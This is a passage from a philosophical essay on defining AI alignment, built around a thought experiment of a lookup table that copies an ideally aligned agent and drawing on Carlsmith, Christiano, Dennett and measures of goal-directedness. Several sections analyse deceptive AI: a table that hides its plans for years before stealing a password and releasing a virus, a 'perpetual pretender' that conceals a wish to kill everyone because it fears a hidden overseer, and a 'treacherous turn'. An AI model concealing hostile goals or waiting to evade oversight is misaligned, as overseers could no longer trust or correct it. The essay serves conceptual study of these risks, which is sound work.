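A rule against ever causing a catastrophe would be too strict, because even the aligned table could cause one by acting on a forged lab report. Carlsmith notes that any system will make a disastrous mistake or fall for a trick on some physically possible inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that if bad outcomes count as evidence of misalignment, "misalignment" becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. It recommends judging a system against intentions or other targets that people have fixed in advance.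 The rule is also too lax, because a table with "Do nothing" in every entry would satisfy it but be useless.

A rule against unintended behavior has a different problem, because it covers honest errors such as the mistaken stock forecast. A better definition judges each response by what the system had to go on. Let *A*(*h*) be the set of responses to a history *h* that are acceptable in light of people's aims and the information in *h*. Then:

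A system is aligned if and only if, for every possible history *h*, its response to *h* belongs to *A*(*h*).

A reasonable investment that happens to lose money would pass. So would the advice based on the forged report, if the forgery was good enough. The table that does nothing would fail, because doing nothing is not an acceptable response to an ordinary request for a summary. The three standards treat the three tables differently:

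| | Carlsmith's full alignment | Never causes a catastrophe | Always responds acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned table | Passes | May fail | Passes |
| Catastrophic table | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Table that does nothing | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The new definition leaves out objectives, but a defender of the dispositional view can still use it to tell misalignment from incompetence, because it covers all histories. A medical system that recommends ten times the right dose might be careless with decimal points, or it might be trying to kill the patient, and that one response doesn't show which. A careless system would make the same mistake with a doctor watching, and would correct it if somebody pointed it out. A murderous one would get the dose right whenever a doctor was watching, and would argue for its figure when a nurse questioned it. The defender can call the second pattern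 misalignment and the first incompetence. Some cases will fall in between, but Carlsmith expects the same of his own distinction. He says he has no rigorous way to trace bad behavior to objectives, and doubts that the line is always deep or easy to draw.

### Whether the definition is circular

The aligned table copies the responses of an ideally aligned agent. If being aligned means responding as an ideally aligned agent would, the definition is circular. A critic might add that the agent is ideal because it has good goals, so the dispositional view relies on goals even though it is meant to define alignment without them.

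The reference agent, however, only serves to specify the table. The definition above doesn't mention it, and refers to people's aims without saying anything about the system's own. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes alignment as a relation between two things, so any account has to say both what people are trying to align and what they are trying to align it with. The human goals belong to the second part. Wentworth is right that the phrase "what humans want" already contains the idea of a goal, but the goal is a human one, and a definition can refer to it while treating the machine purely as a source of responses.

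For some histories, perhaps the only way to work out an acceptable response is to imagine a well-motivated agent and ask what it would do. Even then, the goals belong to the imagined agent, not to the table. Similarly, a player piano, which plays from holes in a paper roll, reproduces a performance well if it strikes the notes as the pianist struck them. It can do this without having musical intentions, though we may have to mention the pianist's intentions to say what she was doing.

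One remaining difficulty is that people's aims may not cover every history. Carlsmith notes that if a robot's designers had no plans for asteroids, there may be no answer to whether they intended it to react to an impact in a particular way. He suggests asking what they would not have wanted. That helps with asteroids, but it is less clear what people would want after hearing a moral argument that nobody has yet thought of. People who define alignment by goals have a similar problem, because they must say which goals the system ought to have in such cases.

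The other difficulty is that people can have wishes about a machine's motives, such as the man's wish for a companion that cares about him. If *A*(*h*) reflected all human wishes, no response from the table could satisfy that one, and meeting the standard would again depend on the system's goals. The dispositional view therefore has to restrict the standard to what people want a system to do. The worries about theft, deceit and lost control give a reason for the restriction, but it is still a choice.

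### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Several recent definitions imply that the table is aligned, though for different reasons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a common definition on which an AI's "goals, values, and behaviours" must all match what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. Research therefore concentrates on behavior, and in practice much of it uses "alignment" to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Researchers adopted this behavioral definition because they know so little about systems' goals, and they could return to the fuller one if they learned to identify those goals.

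Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals by watching behavior and by probing a model's internal states, and conclude that neither method can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, a definition of alignment that depends on the system's goals has no objective test, whereas a behavioral definition might.

Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts of alignment, two of which bear on the table. Under "Task Reliability", an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, and any output less competent than the best possible one counts as misalignment. This is stricter about mistakes than the dispositional definition, but it treats the table and the reference agent alike, since they make the same mistakes. Under "Takeover Avoidance", an AI is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects. A lookup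 table optimizes for nothing, so the catastrophic table again doesn't count as misaligned.

Defining alignment by good goals, instead of misalignment by bad ones, gives the opposite result. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites the philosopher Leonard Dung's definition, on which a model is aligned if it pursues goals, has values or optimizes an objective that corresponds to what its designers want, and misaligned otherwise. If the tables have no goals, values or objective, then both the catastrophic table and the well-behaved one are misaligned. Neither approach can distinguish the table that kills people from the one that doesn't.

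Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, come closer to the dispositional view. They represent people's intentions as a collection of specific requirements and ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet ones it has not encountered. They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a branch of theory that studies when success on a sample is likely to carry over to new cases. Their summary of the framework does not refer to what the system wants. They show how much independent evaluation is enough to provide rigorous evidence of alignment across the represented requirements. Choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open problem, though it is solved by assumption in the thought experiment.

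According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, definitions proposed in 2026 by OpenAI and the AI evaluation organization METR count unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behavior as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. By these definitions, the catastrophic table is misaligned even before it releases the virus if it uses a password without permission. The word "deceptive" is ambiguous, however. If deceiving requires an intention to mislead, no table can deceive. If it only requires saying false things that people are likely to believe, the aligned table deceives whenever it claims to have thought about a question, while the reference agent, which gives the same answer truthfully, does not. A definition that refers only to conduct can therefore distinguish between two systems with identical outputs, because whether a statement is true may depend on what is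 inside the system that produces it.

*Norms at a Price* (2026) goes furthest in setting motives aside. It rejects the demand that AI models obey norms because they have truly internalized them, on two grounds. First, nobody could certify that a model complied for the right reasons. Second, even a certified disposition would be the wrong target, because in people moral competence comes with the standing to weigh reasons and make exceptions, and so to have the final say over one's own conduct. For the most important prohibitions, the paper argues, "we do not need the agent to refrain *for the right reasons*", and refraining should not be an achievement at all. The aligned table fits that description unusually well, because nothing inside it considers the theft when it refuses to break into the neighbor's bank account.

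## The view that the table is not aligned because it is not trying to do anything

On the motivational view, whether a system is aligned depends on what it wants, intends or is trying to do. The table outputs a refusal when asked to break into the neighbor's bank account, but without any concern for the neighbor or respect for the law. It doesn't want, intend or try to do anything, so on this view it is not aligned, however well it responds.

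A cash machine that always pays out the right amount is accurate, but nobody would call it honest, and adding more buttons that work perfectly wouldn't change that. The lookup table is like a cash machine with an enormous number of buttons. Each new entry gives it a good response to one more situation without making it care about the person using it.

### Definitions that mention motives

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described "intent alignment" as an AI trying to do what its user wants. By his definition, an AI that is not trying to do that is misaligned. His stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

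The word "trying" separates motive from success. An assistant who buys the wrong medicine because he misread the label was trying to do as he was told, so he was careless but not misaligned. Builders of AI likewise have to make a system try to help and make it good at helping. Failing at the first seems more dangerous, because a skilled enemy hides what he is doing, while a clumsy helper usually wants to hear about his mistakes.

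Taken literally, Christiano's definition makes the table misaligned, and a stone too, because neither is trying to do what anyone wants. But he was talking about systems that would do for people everything that people now do for each other, so he probably wasn't thinking of things that don't try to do anything.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) use "alignment" to mean that an AI's goals and motivations match those of its principal, the person or group it acts for. They write that to be intent aligned, a system "needs to have intentions and goals in a meaningful sense". Of the four desirable properties they compare (alignment, transparency, explainability and truthfulness), alignment is the only one they judge by a system's internal motivation and the only one they think simple systems cannot have.

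They could have defined alignment by outputs, as they did truthfulness. In their terms, a truthful AI says only what is true, and an honest AI says only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a public standard partly because it doesn't require anyone to work out what it means for an AI to believe something. A lookup table could be truthful if all its stored statements were true, but it could not be honest, because it has no beliefs. Similarly, it could not be aligned, because it is not trying to do anything.

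Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe alignment as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. One agent is maximally aligned with another if its only desire is to see the other's desires satisfied, though it may still act wrongly because it has a false belief or can't carry out what it intends. The paper leaves open how to measure the overlap, but one simple measure would be the share of pairs of outcomes that both agents rank in the same order. The table has no ranking to compare, so its score is undefined rather than zero, and it is neither aligned with anyone nor opposed to anyone.

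That definition is in an appendix. In the main text, Askell and colleagues call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and many of their detailed criteria concern outputs, such as asking relevant follow-up questions or politely refusing to help build a bomb. The aligned table would do these things. But Askell and colleagues also say that an AI should not simply imitate the answers of a seemingly humble and honest expert. They worry about a model that implies it can book a flight when it can't. The table can book whatever its reference agent can, but it does imitate such an expert when it claims to have thought about a question. They add in the appendix that it would be difficult for an assistant to always be helpful, honest and harmless without also being highly aligned in the sense of sharing people's desires. That is plausible for any assistant that people could build, but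 the imagined table meets nearly all the output criteria without having any desires.

All three definitions exclude the table, but they were clearly written with agents in mind. The table could either fail them or fall outside their scope, as a stone isn't a bad chess player because it doesn't play chess. Either reading is enough for the motivational view, which needs only the result that the table isn't aligned. But if the definitions don't apply, they are weak evidence that something without goals must count as a failure. Jha and colleagues suggest that people with different conceptions of alignment often disagree about what they are trying to align, not just about the properties they want it to have. The table is useless to a researcher who wants to give an agent good motives, but it would be a perfect result for one who adjusts a language model until its observable behavior is what users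 or developers want.

### The parallel with intelligence

The motivational view can also borrow from Block, who held that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. The argument would run as follows:

1. Block's machine replies sensibly to everything anyone might type, but it is not intelligent.
2. Perfect responses are therefore not sufficient for intelligence.
3. Alignment is like intelligence in this respect: perfect responses are not sufficient for it unless the right sort of process produces them.
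4. The right sort of process involves wanting, intending or trying.
5. The aligned table responds perfectly, but nothing in it wants, intends or tries.
6. The aligned table is therefore not aligned.

McDermott would reject premise 1. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts it but says the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behavior, which would undermine step 2. Neither objection matters much here, because premises 3, 4 and 5 lead to the conclusion on their own. Block's machine only makes premise 3 more plausible, by giving an example of a property that perfect responses don't guarantee. The argument therefore depends on whether alignment is more like intelligence or more like the safety of a bridge.

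Christiano, like Askell and colleagues, uses "aligned" in the way we use "loyal". A system can be aligned and still get things wrong, just as a loyal soldier who misreads a map and shells his own side is still loyal. "Safe" works differently, because a bridge that collapses was not safe even if its engineer made an honest mistake. Yet writers who define alignment by motives often want the word to cover results as well. Evans and colleagues, for example, agree in principle that an aligned system can make mistakes, but for most of their discussion they assume that it both intends to help and does help.

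Suppose a hospital has relied for ten years on a machine that the staff call wise, caring and aligned, and then an engineer opens it and finds a lookup table. The staff would stop calling it wise or caring. Whether they should also stop calling it aligned depends on what they meant when they used the word with patients. They can keep it if they meant that the machine would never harm anyone, which is as true as before, but not if they meant that the machine was on the patients' side, because that was never true.

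So premise 3 holds if "aligned" is defined by motives, but not if alignment is like the safety of a bridge, and both are ordinary uses of the word. The parallel explains the motivational view well, but it gives opponents little reason to change their minds.

### The perpetual pretender

A better argument uses a perfect actor, like someone who feels no pain but behaves exactly as if they did. An AI might refuse to steal because it wants to help people, or because it wants to be rid of them and believes stealing would get it caught.

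The perpetual pretender is an imagined AI that has a hostile goal but behaves ideally in every possible situation, even when an attack looks certain to succeed. Suppose it wants to wipe out humanity but behaves well because it suspects that a hidden overseer would destroy it at the first wrong move. It will attack only when it is certain that there is no overseer. No history of inputs can make it certain, because a clever enough overseer could fake any evidence. Even a password left on a screen or twenty years without any sign of supervision could be a trap, so the pretender keeps waiting and does exactly what the reference agent would do.

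Most discussions of deceptive AI are about a different kind of system from the perpetual pretender. Evans and colleagues describe a "treacherous turn", in which an AI fools its principal into believing it is aligned until it can seize power. The dispositional view already counts this AI as misaligned, because it attacks in some possible history. They suggest that a guarantee of truthfulness could expose such an AI if someone asked whether, in any situation, it would knowingly do things its principal would disapprove of after learning the relevant facts. A treacherous AI would have to say yes or lie. The perpetual pretender could truthfully say no, at least if the principal's disapproval is about what it does and not why.

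The pretender would have to lie about other things. If a user asks the reference agent what it wants most, it truthfully answers that it wants to help. The pretender has to give the same answer, which is false in its case. The table's answer is the same and also false, but the table does not intend to deceive anyone.

If the pretender is misaligned, then ideal behavior in every possible situation is not sufficient for alignment, and the dispositional view is wrong. Many people will find it obvious that a system that wants everyone dead is misaligned. But definitions of alignment differ on this, and Carlsmith's counts the pretender as fully aligned, despite its objectives, because it never engages in misaligned behavior on any physically possible input.

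Christiano's definition is harder to apply. A plumber who cares only about his fee is still trying to fix the sink, as his customer wants. Similarly, the pretender is trying to carry out its user's requests, if only to stay alive. Christiano presumably wouldn't call it aligned, since he describes the paperclip AI by what it wants. But he also describes that AI as working at cross purposes to humanity, which the pretender never does.

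Here is how four definitions classify the two systems, along with a well-meaning bungler that wants only to help but often misplaces decimal points:

| | Aligned table | Perpetual pretender | Well-meaning bungler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always responds acceptably | Aligned | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Carlsmith's full alignment | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Trying to do what the user wants | Not aligned | Unclear | Aligned |
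| Overlap between rankings of outcomes | No score | Low | High |

The pretender is a strong objection to the dispositional view, but it doesn't show that the table is misaligned. The pretender's flaw seems to be its hostile goal, and the table doesn't have one. We could define an aligned system as one that behaves ideally and has no hostile goals, which would exclude the pretender and include the table. To exclude the table too, the definition would have to require good goals, as the motivational view does. Christiano and Askell and colleagues include that requirement in their definitions, but the case of the pretender gives no reason to accept it.

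### Whether an idle goal is a goal

A defender of the dispositional view can deny that the pretender is possible. Suppose a man says he wants to live in Norway, but turns down a job in Oslo, a free apartment and a residence permit. If he would turn down every offer that anyone could make, he doesn't seem to want to live there. The pretender would likewise pass up every possible chance to attack, so by the same reasoning it doesn't seem to want to attack.

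*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, a defense of behaviorism, offers a principle that fits this reply. Responding to cases like Putnam's super-spartans, it argues that behaviorists have typically claimed only that a difference in state of mind makes a discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave. A stoic who never groans but would take a painkiller if nobody was looking meets that condition. The paper is about human minds, but if the principle also holds for AI, a hostile goal that made no difference to behavior in any situation would not be a goal, and the description of the pretender would make no sense.

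The goal might still affect the pretender's thoughts. Each night it might work on the design of a virus and recalculate the odds that the overseer exists. An engineer who could read its internal states would find these plans, but someone who only talked to it would not. But a novelist's AI might work out a villain's plan in the same detail without wanting to kill anyone. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Marzieh Zare makes the similar point that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character. Part of what makes a plan the system's own is that the system would carry it out under some condition, so we would still need to know what the pretender would do.

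There is such a condition, but it is inside the machine. If a fault erased the pretender's suspicion that someone is watching, it would attack. If a similar fault convinced the reference agent that nobody was watching, it would go on helping. Block's conditionals for capacities, which mention internal states as well as inputs, can express the difference:

- If the pretender is sure that there is no overseer and a password appears on the screen, it steals the password.
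- If the reference agent is sure that there is no overseer and a password appears on the screen, it warns the administrator.

The man who turns down the trip to Norway may be in the same position. Perhaps he is unshakably convinced that he would die on the journey. If a drug cured him of the fear and he packed his bags the next morning, we would say that he had wanted to go all along. The pretender's goal similarly affects what it would do if one of its beliefs changed, which is an ordinary way for a goal to matter. That seems enough to make the pretender a coherent possibility.

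The defender could count internal changes among the possible situations. The pretender would then fail the behavioral test because it would behave badly after some of those changes. But almost any system would fail too, including the reference agent after a fault that reversed its goals. To avoid this, the test would have to consider only changes that leave a system's goals alone, and the definition would then depend on goals again. If a system never responds in misaligned ways to any physically possible input, Carlsmith instead treats preventing capability changes that might alter this as a separate problem, though one that should especially concern designers who plan to improve the system. This keeps the definition simple, but it means calling the pretender fully aligned.

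The appeal to internal changes does not help the case against the table, because the table has no suspicion holding back an attack. Someone could rewrite its entries to make it attack, but the hostility would come from the new entries.

### Humans in the service of ants

Stories about helpers who don't care might seem to support the motivational view. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* presents imaginary memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' interests. In the first, the humans build bridges for "the beloved ants" and take deep satisfaction in spearing an anteater. When a disease the humans don't understand begins killing large numbers of ants, they carry on with their usual tasks while colonies collapse, and are "not especially troubled".

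Conitzer counts the humans as aligned with the ants if they act as the ants would wish, where the wishes involve only ideas that ants can grasp. His complaint isn't that the humans care too little to be aligned, as a reader may feel. In the third memoir, the humans know enough about disease to identify the fungus killing the ants, but they do little more for the ants than before. Conitzer says it doesn't matter for his purposes whether they are unhappy about the deaths, insofar as their actions are the same. In the second memoir, the humans do have feelings about the ants, and the results are dreadful. They farm anteaters and drop them next to the colonies for the satisfaction of killing the anteaters, and they are genuinely sad when one eats some ants first.

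In all these stories, the problem is something the humans do or fail to do. Humans who cared more about the ants might have looked for a cure, so caring is a reason to expect better conduct. To match the aligned table, the humans in a story would have to do everything the ants could want, in every situation, without feeling anything for them. The ants would then lose nothing unless they also wanted the humans to care.

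Conitzer's last memoir raises a problem for both views. In it, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand space travel and modern physics. He doubts that the question has a meaning, because ants that understood such things would have to be different from real ants. If people are to a superintelligent AI as ants are to us, there may be no fact about what people would want in some situations. The table would then have no ideal response to store, and there would be no human wish for a well-motivated AI to try to satisfy.

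### Zare's durable dispositions

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare asks for more than good conduct, drawing on Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a merely continent one. Both might return a lost wallet, but the continent person has to overcome an urge to keep it, while the virtuous person's reason and feelings agree. The pretender is worse than continent, since it acts well against its inclinations without thinking that it ought to. The table has no inclinations, so it is neither virtuous nor continent.

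Zare also denies that a stable output policy is automatically a value. Something like a value should influence perception, planning and action even when the situation changes superficially, persist when there is no immediate approval to gain, and fit with the system's other commitments. The table produces the outputs that such a value would produce, but it does no planning that a value could influence.

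To sketch the requirement mathematically, let *V*(*c*) be the set of internal states that count as well calibrated in context *c*. A disposition is virtuous to the extent that, across relevant contexts and disturbances, the system's states reliably approach and stay in *V*(*c*), and produce actions for reasons that survive superficial changes. People have to use ethical judgment to set a standard for responding well. Zare proposes that they can then identify *V*(*c*) in practice with the states that produce responses meeting that standard. The table's internal state is its list of past inputs, and each list leads to a good response, so by this measure the table is always in *V*(*c*). It still falls short of virtue because it doesn't act for reasons.

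Much of Zare's case for looking inside rests on the limits of testing, but those limits don't matter for a table whose response to every possible history is fixed. Zare also says that the framework "does not say what alignment should consist in", so it doesn't settle whether the table is aligned.

Even so, one of the proposed experiments could distinguish the table from its reference agent. The experimenter disturbs a system's internal state for a sustained period, then stops and checks whether good behavior returns. Suppose the disturbance makes both systems transfer the neighbor's money when they should refuse. Afterwards, the reference agent can remember what it did, confess, and try to return the money. The table's key contains only inputs, so unless a later input mentions the transfer, the table answers the next request as if it had refused.

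This difference doesn't affect the claim that the two machines respond identically as long as they work as designed. A designer could also remove the difference by adding the machine's own past actions to the key, with entries for what the reference agent would do if it found that it had taken the money. The new table would confess and pay the money back without feeling any regret.

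## The view that the table has goals after all

A table that confesses to a theft and pays the money back acts just as it would if it wanted to put things right. On both the dispositional and motivational views, it doesn't want this, but the two views differ on whether that matters for alignment. According to interpretationism, the table does want to put things right, because a system has a goal if attributing the goal reliably predicts its behavior. On this view, the table has the same goals as its reference agent.

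### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known version of the view comes from Dennett, whose idea Shimi borrowed. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction would fail if someone filled the clock with liquid helium. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe, given what it has encountered, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

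People use the intentional stance on each other all the time, and it also works on chess computers. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. Someone who assumes the computer wants to win can therefore rule out most moves, even without knowing which of the rest it will choose.

Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On his view, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires or only seems to.

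The strategy works as well on the aligned table as on the reference agent. Someone who assumes that the machine wants to help people without harming others can predict that it will refuse to break into the neighbor's bank account, however the user phrases the request. Nobody could make such predictions by reading the full table, which is far too long. Dennett's criterion therefore implies that the table wants to help people, although he also thinks that meeting the criterion severely constrains what a believer is like inside.

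A being that could look up any entry would not need the intentional stance. Dennett considers a similar objection about people, in which Martians predict everything that happens on Wall Street by tracking its particles. He answers that a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see what these movements have in common would miss a real pattern in the world they were observing. The table contains such patterns too. Each wording of a request for help with a burglary has its own entry, and in every one the machine refuses to help with a crime. Dennett says that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

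Interpretationism deals well with the catastrophic table, which spends twenty years concealing its plans and then releases a virus. The best way to predict what it will do is to assume that it wants to kill people, so on this view it does. Carlsmith's definition then counts it as misaligned, and Dung's counts the well-behaved table as aligned. Both definitions now distinguish the two tables.

The perpetual pretender is harder for interpretationism. "It wants to help" predicts its behavior perfectly, but so does "It wants to kill everyone and never feels safe enough to try". Both descriptions also fit the aligned table and the reference agent. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be about equally good, and that there may then be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a system has. An interpretationist could choose the simpler description, which doesn't mention a hidden overseer,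 but would then have to say that the pretender wants to help. Anyone sure that the pretender is hostile has a reason to think that goals are more than patterns in outward behavior.

### A measure that depends only on the policy

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. (Matt MacDermott is not the McDermott who wrote about Block's machine.) They represent a goal by a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. They measure how much better they can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues that goal than by guessing at random.

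A system can pursue a goal without being good at it, so they don't just compare its choices with the best ones. For each average score that a system could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. These model policies cover every level of skill. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses the one that predicts the system best. In slightly simplified notation:

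MEG(*π*, *U*) = max E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *x*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *π* is the system's policy, *U* is the utility function, and the maximum is over all the model policies *m* for *U*. The sum is over the system's decisions, where *x* is what the system has observed, *d* is the option it chooses, and *n* is the number of options. E is the average over what happens when the system follows *π*. The first logarithm is close to zero if the model gives the chosen option a high probability, and the second is the value for a random guess.

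In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares and sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The model policy that predicts it best does the same:

- The model's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50, using natural logarithms.
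- A random guess gets log ½ ≈ −0.69.
- The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, the best model predicts its choice with certainty. Since log 1 = 0, the MEG is 0 − log(1/2) ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

Suppose a machine receives either a request to summarize a report or a request to break into a bank account, with equal probability, and can comply or refuse. The utility is 1 if it writes the summary or refuses the break-in, and −1 otherwise. The reference agent and the table both always respond correctly, so each has an MEG of 0.69. The calculation uses only the probability of each response to each request, not how the machine chooses its response. The table, the reference agent and the perpetual pretender therefore have the same MEG for every utility function, in any environment where they receive the same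 inputs.

A high MEG doesn't show that a machine's goals are good for people. A machine that always broke into the account and always refused to write the summary would also score 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such systems could be given a negative score, though for simplicity they don't do this.

MEG also averages over the situations that arise in the modeled environment. If no administrator ever leaves a password on the screen in that environment, the catastrophic table has the same MEG as the aligned one. The dispositional view covers every possible history, including those that never occur, so a MEG calculated from ordinary use could miss the behavior that makes the table misaligned on that view.

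One of the paper's experiments shows that the best-fitting goal can be narrower than the goal that produced the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues simulated a grid of forty squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without going over a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy for each size. The policy's MEG with respect to the goal they had set fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. When they used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted it well. Similarly, the goal that best predicts the table's behavior might be narrower than "help people" and match the particular ways in which the reference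 agent helps.

### Whether the system would adapt

An earlier paper, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), leads to a different conclusion about the finished table. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions came to have different effects. In the paper's example, a firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would probably change them if it knew customers had become more sensitive to price. But a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it wasn't trying to block it.

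They also describe a mouse that starts between two squares on slippery ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chooses, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips to the other side with probability 0.75, the two chances swap. A mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will then choose left, while a device that always chooses right will still choose right.

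The finished table is like that device. If an engineer rewires the machine so that the output "Refuse" transfers the neighbor's money, the table's entries stay the same, so it will still answer the next request for a break-in with "Refuse" and transfer the money. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, the system won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, so in general it isn't an agent.

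But the reference agent would also empty the account unless a message told it about the rewiring, and, as with the reversed rules of tic-tac-toe, the table has an entry for that message too. Whether responding to the message counts as adapting depends on what the policy covers. If it covers every possible history, including those with news about rewiring, then neither machine's policy changes. If it covers only one session, then both machines adapt from one session to the next, much as the mouse can learn from repeated trials. MacDermott and colleagues make the related criticism that the test requires distinguishing ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, but Kenton and colleagues don't define "mechanism". The same mouse counts as an agent if the diagram includes mechanism variables, but not if it leaves them out.

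The two machines clearly differ if new information arrives other than through their inputs. If an engineer directly edited the reference agent's beliefs so that it believed "Refuse" transfers money, it would choose another output. The engineer couldn't make the same change to the table because it has no beliefs to edit.

The verdict can also change if we include the process that made the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces its heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from such processes. Similarly, suppose the table's makers filled it by running the reference agent and would have told that agent about the rewiring. The entries would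 then have been different, so the table and its makers together pass the test. If the table came together by accident, as Block imagined for his machine, no process would have adapted, and the table is like the rock in the pipe. MEG gives the table the same score whether it had makers or arose by accident.

### Every table maximizes something

For any table, we can define a utility function that awards one point each time a system gives the response stored in the table, and nothing for any other response. The table maximizes this function, since it earns *T* points over a lifetime of *T* inputs and no system can earn more. The same construction works for the aligned table, the catastrophic table, the table that does nothing, and a table of random responses.

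Shah used this kind of argument in 2018. As the forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes it, any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make behavior goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the argument with a creature that lies on the ground twitching. The creature maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else.

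If having a goal meant only maximizing some utility function, the aligned table would trivially have goals, but so would the dice table. Dennett himself raises this problem, saying we could claim that the lectern he is speaking from believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts the lectern's behavior perfectly. He answers that the prediction gives us nothing new, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same is true of the one-point-per-response function, because nobody can work out which responses it scores highly without already having the table.

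MacDermott and colleagues have the same problem, because every policy without random choices has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions. They therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces. They solve this by using utility functions that depend on the state of the world and not on the system's actions. They also mention penalizing complicated utility functions as another solution.

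Counting shows why simplicity helps. If each of the small table's 84 entries has two candidate responses, there are 2⁸⁴ ways to fill it. Any fixed language has fewer than 2⁶⁴ descriptions shorter than 64 bits, which is about eight typed characters. So fewer than one table in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, can have a description that short. A table filled by rolling dice almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. It is therefore rare and informative for a short statement of a goal, together with facts about the situation, to predict every entry.

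The aligned table does well by this standard. Human values may be complicated, but the reference agent has to fit inside a computer, whereas the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe. So a description of the agent's goals, whatever they are, is tiny compared with the list of entries they predict.

A simple description in terms of a goal isn't enough to show that a system has that goal, though. "It wants to stay put" is a short description of the lectern, and "It wants nothing to change" is a short description of the table that does nothing. But "It does nothing" is just as short and predicts just as much without mentioning a goal. A better rule is that a system has a goal only if attributing the goal predicts its behavior more simply than any description without goals. By that rule, the lectern and the table that does nothing have no goals. The aligned table probably has goals, since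 it's hard to think of a short description of its responses that doesn't mention what people want.

### Grace's reply about coherence

Coherence arguments hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste resources by its own standards, so a capable agent will tend to act as if it were maximizing the average value of some utility function. From this, some people concluded that advanced AI would pursue goals in a worrying way. Shah objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, because twitching on the ground also maximizes a utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) judged him broadly correct but found the issue more complex than he had suggested.

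Grace agrees that an agent could be coherent without seeming goal-directed, but gives two reasons why coherence still matters. First, an argument can show that some kinds of behavior are more likely than others without ruling any out. Second, an agent's coherence depends on what it actually prefers, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior.

She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than the one it could have had for $5. An observer could say the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or that it likes talking to the gym's sales program. But suppose it really prefers its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these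 preferences differently in different comparisons. It then has a reason to change, and its behavior will change if it can notice and correct the problem.

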